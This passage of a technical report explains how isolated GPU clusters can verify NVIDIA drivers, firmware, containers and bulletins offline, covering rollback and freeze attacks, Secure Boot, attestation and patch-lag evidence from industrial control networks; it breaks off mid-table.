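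In that older edition, the enclosed key had the same name as NVIDIA's online repository key, so a site could compare it with a copy from elsewhere. Newer packages also contain their own key file. If its fingerprint doesn't match any key the site already trusts, staff have to rely on the checksum of the outer file. They should verify that checksum before installation, because installing an Ubuntu package can run scripts with full administrator rights. The package tool can unpack the file without running anything, so staff can inspect the key first.

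NVIDIA's standalone installer contains an internal checksum that detects damage, and NVIDIA publishes other checksums on its download servers, but there is no separate signature for staff to verify. The authenticity of a checksum therefore depends on the HTTPS connection used to download it. NVIDIA's checksum list for the CUDA toolkit has traditionally used MD5, a hash function for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. Creating a file that matches an existing file's hash is much harder, so the list is still useful against ordinary tampering. A site can instead compute SHA-256 hashes of two separate downloads and record the hash if they match.

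NVIDIA's *Installation Guide for Linux* (2026) also describes installing CUDA libraries through Conda and through Python's package tool, pip. NVIDIA offers plain archives with a machine-readable index as well. These routes mostly rely on hashes. With pip, a developer can list the expected hash of each package in a file, and pip then rejects any package that doesn't match. This works well offline, provided that somebody obtained the right hashes beforehand.

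AMD's Offline Installer Creator has a similar gap. The package manager can check signatures while the tool collects packages on the connected machine, but the site builds the finished installer, so AMD can't have signed it. The site should sign the installer before transferring it.

### Kernel modules and Secure Boot

With Secure Boot, each stage of startup checks the next. The server's firmware checks a small boot program called shim, which Microsoft has signed for most Linux distributions. Shim checks the boot loader and kernel with the distributor's key, and the kernel then checks each module.

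The signature on NVIDIA's kernel module often comes from the Linux distributor rather than NVIDIA. Ubuntu signs the precompiled modules it publishes. SUSE appears to offer something similar, since it lists a package called nv-prefer-signed-open-driver among the fixes for one driver flaw. These signatures show that the distributor built the module. The distributor had to check NVIDIA's code when obtaining it, and the site can't repeat that check from the finished module.

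When a site builds modules with DKMS, the private signing key is usually stored on the same server, where an attacker with root access could use it to sign a malicious module that Secure Boot would accept. It is safer to build and sign modules on one well-protected machine and give the other servers only the public key. `modinfo` shows who signed a module, and `mokutil` lists the keys the site has enrolled.

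The kernel does not check whether a module is the current version. It will load an old driver with a known flaw if it trusts the signer and the driver is compatible.

### Containers and firmware

NVIDIA signs images in NGC, its container catalogue, and a free tool called Cosign can check them against NVIDIA's public key. The registry stores each signature separately from its image, so Docker's save command exports the image without the signature, and staff need a tool that copies both. Cosign also normally checks a public log of signatures over the internet. Offline, staff have to either supply saved proof from the log or turn this check off and rely only on NVIDIA's key.

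A container image's tag, such as a version number, can be reassigned to an image with different contents. In 2022 NVIDIA published new driver images for the GPU Operator by overwriting the existing tags, so two sites that downloaded the same tag a week apart could have had different files. The image's hash, called its digest, changes whenever its contents change, so the site's records should include the digest.

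Firmware is different because the device itself checks the signature. Gu and colleagues describe how the H100 does this. The GPU has a security processor called the FSP, whose permanent startup code checks the FSP's firmware. If the board has a separate root-of-trust chip, that chip checks it too. The FSP then checks the first part of the GSP firmware, which checks the rest. None of these checks needs a network.

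The driver passes the FSP the firmware's address, hashes, a signature and the public key. Since an attacker could supply a false key, the chip must compare the key with something fixed in its hardware, though NVIDIA keeps the details private. A technician outside the cluster can't reproduce this check on a laptop. Staff should compare the downloaded bundle's hash with the vendor's, if one is published, because a damaged file may otherwise cause trouble only once the servers are down for the update.

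### Are the security bulletins signed?

NVIDIA announced the GitHub bulletins in three formats and mentioned no signatures for any of them. An isolated site should therefore treat each bulletin as unsigned unless a signature file accompanies it. By changing the version number listed as fixed in a bulletin, an attacker could make a script report every vulnerable server as safe.

One of the formats, CSAF, supports signatures but doesn't require them from every publisher. OASIS, which maintains the standard, defines several levels of publisher. At the highest level, a "trusted provider" must supply a hash and an OpenPGP signature, according to Greenbone's *Understanding CSAF 2.0 Stakeholders and Roles*. The Linux company Red Hat, for example, supplies a separate signature file and a hash file with each of its CSAF files, as its *CSAF VEX documents now generally available* explains. OASIS advises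 users to check each file's integrity and signature before a program reads it.

Git partly makes up for this. Each saved state of a repository has an identifier computed from its contents and history, so two people who download NVIDIA's repository over different connections can compare identifiers to check that they have the same bulletins. GitHub may mark some changes as "verified", but that may mean only that someone made the change through GitHub's website, in which case the signature is GitHub's own.

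### An old driver that passes every check

NVIDIA (2026) dates driver 580.126.16 to 9 February 2026 in its release notes. If a technician copied NVIDIA's repository in March and carried the copy into an isolated cluster on 1 June, APT would find a valid signature and matching hashes. Secure Boot would accept the kernel module once the distributor or the site had signed it, and the GPU would accept the GSP firmware.

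The server would still lack the May fixes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24198* (2026) lists every R580 driver before 580.159.03 as affected, including those for data-centre GPUs. CIRCL gives the same threshold for the most severe of the May flaws. No one could learn this from the March copy, because the technician made it before NVIDIA released the fixed version.

NVIDIA (2026) released the fix in 580.159.03 on 28 April, three weeks before the bulletin. The release notes list repairs for a black screen, debugger crashes and a flood of hardware interrupts, among other things, but no security flaws, so even a careful reader might have missed the fix. A site that routinely brings in the latest release of its branch could have had the fix before it knew about the flaw.

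A driver can have the security fixes without being the newest release. *Security update to latest Legacy Branch of drivers 580.159.04* records that the FreeBSD operating system moved its R580 package to that release after the May bulletin. A server with 580.159.03, one release behind, also had the May fixes. For security, an isolated site mainly needs to know that a driver is at or above the fixed version, which is easier to establish offline than whether NVIDIA has released something newer.

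### Rollback and freeze attacks

An attacker can exploit this gap without forging anything. In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies an old file with a valid signature so that the victim installs a version with known flaws. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the same old list of packages, so the victim concludes that no updates exist.

Cappos, Samuel, Baker and Hartman described such attacks in *A Look In the Mirror* (2008). They examined ten package managers and found that a malicious mirror could exploit all of them, despite their security mechanisms. To see how hard running such a mirror would be, they applied under false credentials to host official mirrors for five distributions, and all five accepted them.

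In an isolated cluster, the outside workstation and the transfer media take the place of the mirror. Anyone who controls them can choose which signed files the cluster receives. A freeze can also happen without an attacker, for example if the script that refreshes the outside copy fails and nobody notices for three months.

Package managers normally won't replace an installed package with an older one unless an administrator forces the downgrade. This protects servers that already have the newer driver. A new server, a reinstalled one or a freshly built container has no newer version to compare with, so it will install whatever version is in the internal repository.

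The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that deals with these attacks. It grew out of the same line of research and divides the signing among four roles:

- **Root** lists the keys that the other roles may use.
- **Targets** lists the files and their hashes.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every list, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
- **Timestamp** identifies the current snapshot and expires quickly, often within a day.

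A TUF client remembers the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones, which prevents rollback. It also rejects expired lists, so an attacker who withholds updates can keep the client on an old list only until the timestamp expires.

NVIDIA's Linux repositories use the ordinary APT and RPM formats instead of TUF. APT has a simpler version of TUF's metadata expiry. Its release file can include an expiry date, and some Debian repositories use one.

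If a list expires after one day and the transfer to an isolated site takes three, every server inside will reject a good update. Administrators can turn off the expiry check, but they lose the protection against freezing. Setting the clock back is worse because it affects every other program on the server that checks dates. An isolated cluster also needs a reliable clock of its own, since a server whose clock has fallen back a year would accept lists that expired months ago.

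A site can solve this by checking the vendor's expiry date on the connected side, on the day of download. It then signs the collection with its own key and adds an expiry date that suits its transfer schedule. A site with monthly transfers might choose 45 days. The isolated servers check the site's signature and expiry date, so they start raising alarms about two weeks after a missed transfer.

### Checking freshness without a connection

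The simplest remedy is a list of the lowest acceptable version for each driver branch. For the May 2026 flaws, it would look like this:

| Branch | Lowest acceptable version |
|---|---|
| R595 | 595.71.05 |
| R580 | 580.159.03 |
| R535 | 535.309.01 |
| R590, R570 | None; move to another branch |

The last row matters because the UAE Cyber Security Council named R590 and R570 among the affected branches, while OSG listed only R595, R580 and R535 for the Linux update. A script that treats a branch missing from the list as safe would pass drivers that have no fix. Later bulletins raise these minimums, so the list needs a date, an expiry date and the site's signature.

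The script also has to compare each part of a version number as a number. A plain text comparison would put 580.65.06 after 580.159.03, because 6 comes after 1, and the script would accept a much older driver. If the check runs when a server joins the job scheduler, a server with an old driver can't receive work, even if its signatures are valid.

Some minimum versions depend on others. NVIDIA warns that both R580 releases fail to start on certain Hopper GPUs with a VBIOS older than 96.00.68.00. On such a server, staff have to update the GPU's firmware before they can install the minimum driver version, so the list should contain both the firmware and driver minimums.

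Signed timestamps can show when a site collected its information. A timestamping service receives a file's hash, adds the time and signs both. This proves that the file existed by then, and anyone with the service's certificate can check it offline. A timestamp on a driver is weak evidence that the driver is current, because someone can get a new timestamp for an old file. Timestamping NVIDIA's full list of releases and bulletins on the day of download is more useful, because staff inside the isolated site can then see how old their information is.

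Downloading the same file over two independent routes guards against tampering on one of them, as long as staff compare the hashes before the transfer. The two downloads should use different machines and internet connections, and preferably be done by different people. If both downloads come from the same NVIDIA server, the comparison can't detect a file that an attacker replaced at the source.

The same limit applies to the minimum versions. NVIDIA supplied the data in MITRE's record for CVE-2026-24198, and databases such as CIRCL's copy such records. If they agree, nobody altered the number on the way, but NVIDIA could still have got it wrong. A notice written by people who read the bulletin separately, such as the OSG one, may reveal a copying error.

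With hardware rollback protection, the device stores a minimum security version in fuses or protected memory and refuses firmware with a lower one, even if the signature is valid. This check needs no network, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't reset the minimum. But the vendor has to raise the security version when it fixes a flaw, and the device has to record the new minimum. Otherwise, the device will still accept the vulnerable firmware.

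### The repository key change of 2022

On 27 April 2022 NVIDIA began replacing the key that signs its Linux repositories. It told users to delete the old key, 7fa2af80, and install the new one. APT rejected the repository on servers without the new key, and some GPU Operator containers failed to start on Ubuntu for the same reason. Older NGC base images could also contain the old key, which caused errors when developers installed packages in them. Finished containers that never installed updates kept working.

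An isolated cluster with a saved copy of the repository would have had no problem at first, since the old signatures still matched the old key. If the next import lacked the new key, signature checks would have failed, and staff would have needed a second transfer before they could install anything.

NVIDIA's instructions for replacing its old signing key required users to trust a fresh HTTPS download, as they had the first time, instead of using the old key to authenticate the new one. TUF requires both the old and new root keys to sign a change of root keys, so an offline client can verify the change with the keys it already trusts. A site can approximate this by checking the new key's fingerprint over two routes and then signing the new key with the site's own key.

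Several alarming error messages from that period probably had innocent causes. NVIDIA documents a case in which an index file's size differed from the one listed in the release file, which can happen when a mirror is halfway through an update. A user on NVIDIA's forum followed the instructions and still got a failed hash check on an old CUDA package. The package may have been re-signed, which changes its hash because an RPM signature is part of the package file, and an outdated index would then no longer match. Staff who see such an error should fetch the files again over another route rather than override the check, since the cause might be an attack.

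To verify a repository copy from 2021, a server has to trust the vendor's old key, but then it would also accept anything somebody signs with that key today. It is better to verify the archive once on a separate machine, record the hashes and sign the collection with the site's own key, so that the production servers never need the old key.

### The stolen signing certificates

In February 2022, two months before the key change, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked some of its data. The leak included two certificates with their private keys, which NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. Within days, security researchers found NVIDIA signatures on malware, including copies of the password-stealing tool Mimikatz.

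The two stolen NVIDIA certificates had already expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. But Windows still loads some kernel drivers with expired certificates to keep old hardware working, and these certificates were old enough to qualify. An attacker could therefore present a new malicious driver as an old NVIDIA one. The signature would show that the file had not changed since it was signed and that someone had used NVIDIA's key, but the file would not have come from NVIDIA.

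These certificates don't sign NVIDIA's Linux packages, so the theft did not directly threaten Linux clusters. NVIDIA's only stated reason for the April key change was to ensure "security and reliability", and it did not link the change to the break-in. There is no public evidence that the repository key leaked. The theft is a greater danger to Windows servers and to any Windows workstation a site uses to collect and scan downloads. Microsoft can block individual certificates and drivers through blocklists that Windows checks, but an isolated machine gets a new list only when somebody carries it in.

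Revocation is even more manual for Linux repositories. The package manager accepts signatures from any key in its folder and doesn't check online whether the owner has withdrawn it, so an administrator has to delete a withdrawn key from every server and container image. Someone outside the cluster should therefore look for news of stolen or changed keys during the regular search for bulletins.

### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

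Most servers rely on Microsoft certificates from 2011 for Secure Boot. Two of them expired in June 2026: the one that covers shim and the startup code of many add-in cards, and the one that authorizes changes to the server's lists of trusted and blocked software. A third, which covers Windows, expired in October.

Servers still started after those dates, because their firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a boot program. But a server without Microsoft's 2023 replacement certificates will reject a new shim that has only a 2023 signature, so an ordinary Linux update could leave it unable to start with Secure Boot on. The server could reject the startup code in a new GPU or network card for the same reason.

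A connected server may receive the new certificates through its operating system's update service. On an isolated server, staff have to install them, often as part of a BIOS update. A replacement for the certificate that authorizes changes must normally be signed with the server maker's key. `mokutil --db` lists the certificates for boot software, and `mokutil --kek` lists those that authorize changes. Both commands are worth running on every server before the next shim update.

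The expiry of the 2011 certificates doesn't affect a site's own key for DKMS modules, because shim stores that key separately and Linux doesn't normally reject a module whose signing certificate has expired. Deleting the 2011 certificates too early would be a mistake, since existing boot programs and cards may still depend on them.

### GPU attestation

File signatures apply to what goes into a server. To check what a GPU is running, an operator can use attestation. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the attestation process for an H100 in confidential computing mode, which protects a virtual machine's data from the owner of the host server.

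Each GPU has a unique secret key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key for signing reports. A measurement is a hash of a component or its configuration, and each report has 64 measurement records. A program called the verifier then works through these steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the topmost certificate with its own local copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
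2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been withdrawn.
3. It requests the report and checks its signature.
4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for them, in files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). It checks the signatures on these files as well.
5. It compares each measurement with the values that NVIDIA allows.

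Most of this works in an isolated cluster if staff prepare for it:

| Part of the check | Without NVIDIA's online services |
|---|---|
| Certificate signatures | Works, with local copies of the root certificates |
| Signature on the report | Works |
| Reference values | Works, if staff have brought in the RIM files for the exact driver and VBIOS versions |
| Comparison of measurements | Works |
| Revocation | Doesn't work, unless someone brings in recent signed replies |

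Staff can bring in the reference files with each update because NVIDIA signs them, and the verifier can check those signatures with a local root certificate. If staff leave out the file for a new VBIOS, a healthy GPU will fail attestation because the verifier has nothing to compare it with.

Revocation is harder to check offline. The certificates aren't secret, so staff outside could ask NVIDIA's service about each one and carry the signed replies in. But each GPU has its own identity certificate, so a cluster with 100 eight-GPU servers has 800 to check, and the replies expire. Some verifiers also include a random number in each request to prevent the reuse of old replies, so they would reject a saved one. A site that skips the revocation check can still learn that the GPU had a genuine NVIDIA identity and approved firmware, but not whether NVIDIA has since withdrawn a certificate. A site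 could record the date of its last revocation check with every result and set a maximum age for that check.

Attestation alone doesn't solve the freshness problem. The verifier looks up the reference values for whatever version the GPU reports, so old firmware that matches its own old reference file can pass. NVIDIA could withdraw the certificate behind that file, but a disconnected verifier can't check for that. After the signatures pass, the site still has to compare the reported driver and VBIOS versions with its minimum-version list.

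Few isolated clusters are likely to have this form of attestation. Gu and colleagues needed a processor with confidential computing enabled, and their eight-GPU server supported only one GPU per protected virtual machine at the time. Many training clusters run jobs directly on the host, without virtual machines. Some management controllers may provide attestation without confidential computing, because the Redfish server management standard defines a way to request signed measurements from components. A buyer can ask the server maker about this, and about offline reference values, before ordering.

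The report also covers only the GPU, not CUDA libraries in containers or the firmware of the server's management controller. The verifier should run on a separate, well-protected machine where possible, because an attacker who controls the server could alter a verifier running on it to report success whatever the GPU returned.

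## Patch lag in isolated industrial networks

A site can use version checks and attestation to see what each machine is running today, but not how long the machine waited for its last fix. Operators of isolated GPU clusters don't appear to have published figures on that delay. The available evidence comes mostly from power stations, waterworks and factories, many of which have kept their control networks apart from the internet for decades. Engineers call the equipment on these networks operational technology (OT) or industrial control systems (ICS). Much of it consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and the Windows PCs that staff use to supervise them. PLCs are small, rugged computers that run pumps, valves and motors.

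### What counts as patch lag

Patch lag ends only when a machine is running the fixed version. If a server started running driver 580.159.03 on 30 June 2026, its patch lag was 63 days, counted from NVIDIA's release on 28 April. Counting from the bulletin of 19 May would give 42 days, and ending the count when the file reached the internal package server would shorten the figure further. Each machine has a separate lag for each fix, so a site with 100 servers that each needed five fixes has 500 lags to summarize.

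Published figures often measure something else:

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of installed software | Time since the vendor released the version now running | An old version may need no fix, while a month-old one may already lack one |
| Share unpatched on a date | Machines without the fix, divided by all machines that need it | 50% means something different after 30 days than after 500 |
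| Exposure before a fix exists | Time from a flaw's disclosure to the release of a fix | The site can't shorten it by patching faster |
| Patching frequency | How often staff install updates | A monthly round may skip most machines |

*Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (Pauna and Moulinos, 2013), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses the term "window of exposure" for two periods. In general, the window lasts from the disclosure of a flaw until a patch is available. For a single organization, it lasts until staff have patched every affected system, so one forgotten machine can keep it open for years.

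Patch lag is measured from a patch's release, so it excludes any earlier exposure. Experts identified Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged industrial controllers, in mid-June 2010. In 2012, the controllers' maker released a patch for one of the weaknesses Stuxnet exploited. An owner who installed that patch on the day of release would have had a patch lag of zero despite roughly two years of exposure.

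### Machines that nobody patches

Averages summarize patch lag poorly because some machines never get the fix. Suppose an analyst follows ten machines for 180 days after a release. Staff patch four of them, on days 20, 40, 60 and 80, and scrap one unpatched machine on day 50. The other five still lack the fix on day 180.

The four patched machines have an average lag of 50 days, which excludes the five machines that nobody patched. Counting those five as 180 days each raises the average to 122 days, but this figure depends on when the analyst stopped observing. If those five were still unpatched on day 360, the average would be 222 days.

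A survival curve avoids the problem by showing, for each day after the release, the estimated share of machines that still lack the fix. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. On each day when staff patch machines, the analyst takes the number patched, d, and the number that were still unpatched and under observation just before, n. The share still unpatched after several such days is the product of the individual factors:

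S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

| Day | Unpatched machines under observation | Machines patched | Share still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 60 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 80 | 6 | 1 | 57% |

The calculation includes the scrapped machine only until day 50. After day 80 the curve stays flat at 57%. Because it never falls to 50%, the analyst can conclude only that the median lag exceeds 180 days.

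The method assumes that machines that drop out would have received the fix at about the same rate as those that stay. This is doubtful in a factory, where owners may scrap the machines they can't patch. The method also needs dated, repeated observations of the same machines, which few industrial studies have. Products for which the vendor never releases a fix need a separate count, because their patch lag has no starting point.

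### Scans from the internet

Many industrial devices send their model and firmware version to anyone who connects to them. Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, connects to addresses across the internet and stores the replies, so researchers can look for version changes over time.

*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses three years of Shodan data on more than 500 industrial protocols and products. Fewer than 30% of over 100,000 exposed devices moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. The abstract of the longer journal version, from the same year, gives the share as about 50%. Because the 60 days start at disclosure, they can include time before the vendor had a fix.

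Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, followed individual devices instead. They combined Shodan's records with those of Censys, a similar service, for December 2015 to March 2020. They recognized Siemens and Allen-Bradley controllers by serial number, and Tridium building controllers by a name that the owner usually assigns. In the Shodan data, they found:

| Maker | Devices with at least one firmware update | Devices replaced | Devices present for over a year |
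|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.5% | 1.3% | 40.4% |
| Allen-Bradley | 1.8% | 5.0% | 63.1% |
| Tridium | 22.3% | 5.7% | 53.7% |

The Censys data showed a somewhat higher update rate for Tridium, 29.6%. Dodson and colleagues suggest that the rate is higher for building controllers because one contractor often maintains the whole system and may install updates, whereas a PLC contractor may be responsible for a single device.

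These percentages don't measure patch lag directly, because a device that already had the latest firmware had no reason to change, and many devices were visible for less than a year. But short visibility can't explain the Siemens result. Even if all the updates happened on devices visible for over a year, only about 1.2% of those devices received one. A more serious limit is that only about 30% of the Siemens devices reported a usable serial number. Dodson and colleagues think the rest behave similarly, but say this needs more work to confirm.

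The two studies are hard to reconcile, since 30% to 50% in two months is far more than 0.5% or 1.8% over several years. A sample of 500 protocols and products could include many that are easier to update than a PLC, which may explain part of the gap. Dodson and colleagues also tried not to count a new device at an old address as an upgrade. Their figures seem the better guide for PLCs because they come from devices that could be individually identified.

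Even counting devices by scan is difficult. In June 2019, Shodan returned 55,989 results for the port that Allen-Bradley controllers use, but Dodson and colleagues could read only 8,501 of the replies as industrial data. For Modbus, a common industrial protocol, the SANS Internet Storm Center found 54,770 exposed devices in Censys, 33,036 in Shodan and about 6,300 in Shadowserver. The security-rating company Bitsight counted about 170,000 exposed industrial devices a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026).

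None of these devices is isolated, because an internet scan can't reach an isolated network. They may not be typical of devices in connected plants either. Nearly 60% of the Allen-Bradley devices used mobile-phone networks, which suggests they were at remote sites rather than on factory floors. Dodson and colleagues hypothesize that devices without an internet connection behave broadly similarly, since their updates must also pass through contractors and tests. This is reasonable, but they can't test it with data from connected devices alone.

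### Traffic captured inside plants

To study networks that scans can't reach, someone has to install equipment inside them. CyberX, which sold monitoring systems for industrial networks, did this at its customers' sites. It connected a collector to a network switch, and the switch sent the collector a copy of all the traffic. Software then inferred from the packets which devices were present and which systems they ran. The collector sent nothing to the controllers, so it couldn't disturb them.

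CyberX's *Global ICS & IIoT Risk Report* (2017) covers 375 production networks over 18 months. The next edition covers about 850 networks from September 2017 to September 2018, according to Loeb's *Industrial Systems Suffer From Poor Patching, Bad Password Practices* (2018).

| Finding | 2017 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 375 | About 850 |
| Sites with an internet connection | 32% | 40% |
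| Sites with obsolete Windows | 76% | 53% |

Obsolete Windows means versions such as XP and 2000, which no longer receive regular security updates. The percentages are shares of sites rather than computers, so a large plant with a single XP machine counts the same as a plant that runs only XP. The figures measure the age of software rather than patch lag, because Microsoft normally releases no fixes for these versions that staff could install late. An exception was the 2017 Windows XP fix for the flaw that the WannaCry worm used.

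The fall from 76% to 53% may reflect real replacements, but CyberX more than doubled its sample between the two editions. Figures for the same sites in both years would show how much of the change came from new customers.

CyberX presents the internet connections as proof that the "air gap" is a myth. Loeb also reports that many operators believe their networks are isolated and therefore don't need patches. Neither source reports how many sites had staff who believed they were isolated, so the data don't show that 40% of supposedly isolated plants were online. The true share of connected sites may be higher than 40%, because a collector can detect only connections that carry traffic past it during the capture.

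The 2017 edition reports that 32% of sites had a detected connection and 76% had obsolete Windows, but not how many had both. Even if every connected site had obsolete Windows, the remaining 44 percentage points would have to come from the 68% of sites with no detected connection, so at least 65% of those sites had obsolete Windows. The same calculation gives a minimum of 25% for connected sites. The true shares could be almost anything above these minimums, so the totals can't show which group was worse, but they do show that obsolete Windows was common at sites without a detected connection. For 2018, the minimum for those sites falls to 22%.

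More recent research supports CyberX's point that few industrial networks are truly separate. Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, reports that the security company Forescout found that industrial and medical devices often share a network segment with other business equipment. "Isolated" seems to mean that a segment contains no other kinds of device. A segment could meet that standard and still have a route to the internet, or fail it inside a plant with no internet connection.

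### Following one flaw across many devices

An analyst can also count how many affected devices still have a known group of flaws. Armis, which sells software for finding and monitoring devices, did this for two groups of flaws that its own researchers had discovered. URGENT/11, disclosed in July 2019, is a set of eleven flaws in the network code of VxWorks, an operating system used in many controllers. CDPwn, disclosed in February 2020, is a set of flaws in how Cisco's switches, phones and cameras discover one another on a network.

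Armis' *Unpatched, Unprepared, Unprotected* (December 2020) reports that 97% of the industrial devices affected by URGENT/11 and 80% of the devices affected by CDPwn were still unpatched. Vumetric's *Vast Majority of OT Devices Affected by Urgent/11 Vulnerabilities Still Unpatched* (2020), a copy of a news report, states that owners had patched 2.38% of the affected Rockwell Automation devices and less than 1% of those from Schneider Electric.

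The results for the two makers are more informative than the overall 97%, because both companies had released patches. Some other manufacturers had not, at least for medical devices, so the overall figure may include devices that had no patch to install. Armis gives no sample size, and the devices it counted presumably belonged to its customers.

Each result gives the share of devices still unpatched at one point in time. For URGENT/11, 97% of devices remained unpatched after nearly 17 months. If owners continued at the same rate, patching half of them would take more than 30 years. Few controllers will last that long, so most affected devices would be retired unpatched. An average lag for the 3% that were patched would therefore describe a small and unusual minority.

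The Cisco result is a useful comparison because much of the affected equipment sits in ordinary offices. Cisco released patches at the time of disclosure, but four-fifths of the affected devices still lacked them about ten months later. Slow patching is therefore not limited to factories, although the industrial devices did worse.

In its June 2023 figures for Windows-type industrial equipment, Armis reported that 56% of the engineering workstations it tracked had at least one unpatched critical flaw, and 16% had a flaw more than 18 months old for which a working attack existed. If the vendors released fixes promptly, the patch lag on that 16% was already well over a year. The 56% figure is weaker evidence of long patch lag, because a missing fix might have come out only the week before.

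### Flaws without a fix

The monitoring company SynSaber found that vendors offered no patch or other remedy for 35% (about 324) of the 926 CVEs in the industrial advisories that CISA published in the second half of 2022. In the first half of the year, the share was 13% (about 89) of 681 CVEs. These counts cover what vendors released and don't measure how many of the available patches sites installed.

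An isolated site can't install a patch that doesn't exist, so flaws without a patch don't add to patch lag. They do raise the share of machines with known flaws, which can make a site look slow when its vendor is at fault. The share of CVEs without a fix jumped from 13% to 35% within a year, so neither figure is a stable estimate of how often fixes are missing. Each CVE counts once, whether it affects ten devices or a million. Vendors may release some fixes after the count, but some old products will never get one.

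Fewer than half of 364 recorded industrial flaws had a patch, according to a January 2012 conference talk cited by Pauna and Moulinos. They also quote an official of the US government's industrial response team, who said that 60% of patches in 2011 failed to fix the reported flaw. A site could install one of these faulty patches on the day it was released, record a patch lag of zero and still be vulnerable.

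### What operators report

Unlike scans, surveys can include isolated sites, but they rely on what managers know and are willing to say. The security software company Kaspersky and the market research firm VDC Research asked more than 250 decision-makers in energy, utilities, manufacturing and transport how often they patch their industrial systems (Kaspersky, 2025). Of these, 31.4% said monthly, 46.9% every few months and 12.4% once or twice a year.

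These figures are patching frequencies, and they give the patch lag only in the best case, where staff install every available fix on every machine in each round. If fixes come out at random times, monthly rounds then mean an average lag of about two weeks and a maximum of a month, and quarterly rounds mean an average of about six weeks. A site that leaves out half of its machines reports the same frequency, even though the lag on those machines keeps growing.

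TXOne Networks' *2026 Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) shows how large this difference can be. TXOne, which sells protection for industrial systems, and the consultancy Frost & Sullivan surveyed 200 senior security executives in November 2025. According to the report's chapter *From Visibility to Action*, 90% of them apply patches frequently or very frequently, but only 24% say the updates reach more than 90% of their equipment. The main technical obstacles were compatibility with obsolete systems and incomplete knowledge of what equipment they had.

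TXOne's previous results suggest the opposite. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* covers its 2024 report, based on 150 executives, in which 85% of organizations did not patch regularly and most installed patches quarterly or less often. The difference probably comes from the wording, since industrial companies are unlikely to have changed their habits that much between two reports. An executive whose company patches every quarter, after long preparation, might call that frequent in one survey and not regular in another. Neither "frequent" nor "regular" is precise enough to give a patch lag in days.

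TXOne Networks' *The Legacy OT Dilemma Part 2* (May 2026) reported another survey, of 550 decision-makers in six European countries. Six in ten said old Windows versions make up at least half of their industrial environment. The company's discussion of the problem includes Windows 10, which Microsoft stopped supporting in October 2025, so a computer could join the "legacy" group without any change in how its owner patches it.

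The best-known annual survey in the field is run by SANS, a security training company, and sponsored by security vendors. For the 2025 edition, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) analysed answers from 330 professionals. Of the incidents they described, 19% took more than a month to "remediate". The survey measures remediation from containing an attack to restoring normal operation, so this figure is not a measure of patching delay. Christopher also found that vulnerability management programmes had moderate coverage at the upper levels of industrial networks, nearer the business systems, and less among the controllers below.

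The newest surveys focus on attacks. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, writes that a third of organizations in the November 2026 SANS survey reported an incident in their industrial systems, up from 22% a year earlier. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, adds that detection had become slower. Claroty (2026), a security company that also sponsors the SANS survey, asked 2,000 business and technology leaders and found that 58% had experienced an attack affecting their operations within a year. These figures don't measure patch lag, since an organization may report more attacks because it patches late, attackers have become more active, or it has become better at noticing them.

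Managers may also be wrong about their own networks. In an earlier survey, SANS found that confidence often exceeded actual practice, including on how regularly sites patch. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* that 68% of leaders in critical infrastructure can't see every connected device. In 2017, CyberX found unknown devices at 44% of its sites. If a manager reports 90% coverage of an inventory that omits a fifth of the machines, the real coverage may be only 72%.

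### Patching records

A site could measure patch lag directly from its own work records, which can contain both the date of a fix and the date staff installed it. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) uses such records to study 132 delayed tasks from the patching tracker of eight teams at two healthcare organizations, covering October 2016 to May 2021. The researchers selected only late tasks because they wanted to explain the delays. Calculating a typical lag or drawing a survival curve would also require data on the punctual tasks.

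The industrial figure closest to the definition of patch lag is much older. In 2006, the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca estimated that safe patching takes 34 working days, or nearly seven weeks, from a patch's release to its installation on the most critical industrial device. *The Wretched State of OT Firmware Patching*, a blog post by aDolus, which sells software-checking tools, repeats the estimate. The figure comes from one company and describes how long a careful process should take. It is still useful as a rough lower limit for critical equipment at a well-organized plant, since few operators are likely to patch faster than they plan to.

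### The missing comparison

No published study appears to directly compare patch lag at isolated and connected industrial sites. Such a study would need the same products at both kinds of site, proof that the isolated sites were isolated, and installation dates for every machine, including those that never got the fix. CyberX had data from both kinds of network and, as a first step, could have published its figures on obsolete Windows systems separately for each.

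The closest available comparison between internet-exposed and internal controllers comes from two studies that were not designed to provide one. Dodson and colleagues saw a firmware update on 1.8% of internet-exposed devices from Allen-Bradley, a Rockwell Automation brand. Armis found the URGENT/11 patch on 2.38% of affected Rockwell devices inside its customers' networks. These similarly low shares fit the guess that owners treat exposed and internal controllers much alike. The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because Dodson and colleagues counted any update, while Armis counted a particular patch. Many of the networks that Armis monitored probably also had some connection to the internet, so the result provides little evidence about fully isolated plants.

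### Where the results agree and conflict

Most of these organizations have something to sell, and many of their products are meant for customers who can't patch:

| Source | Design | What it measures | Sells security products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Internet scans | Upgrades within 60 days of disclosure | No |
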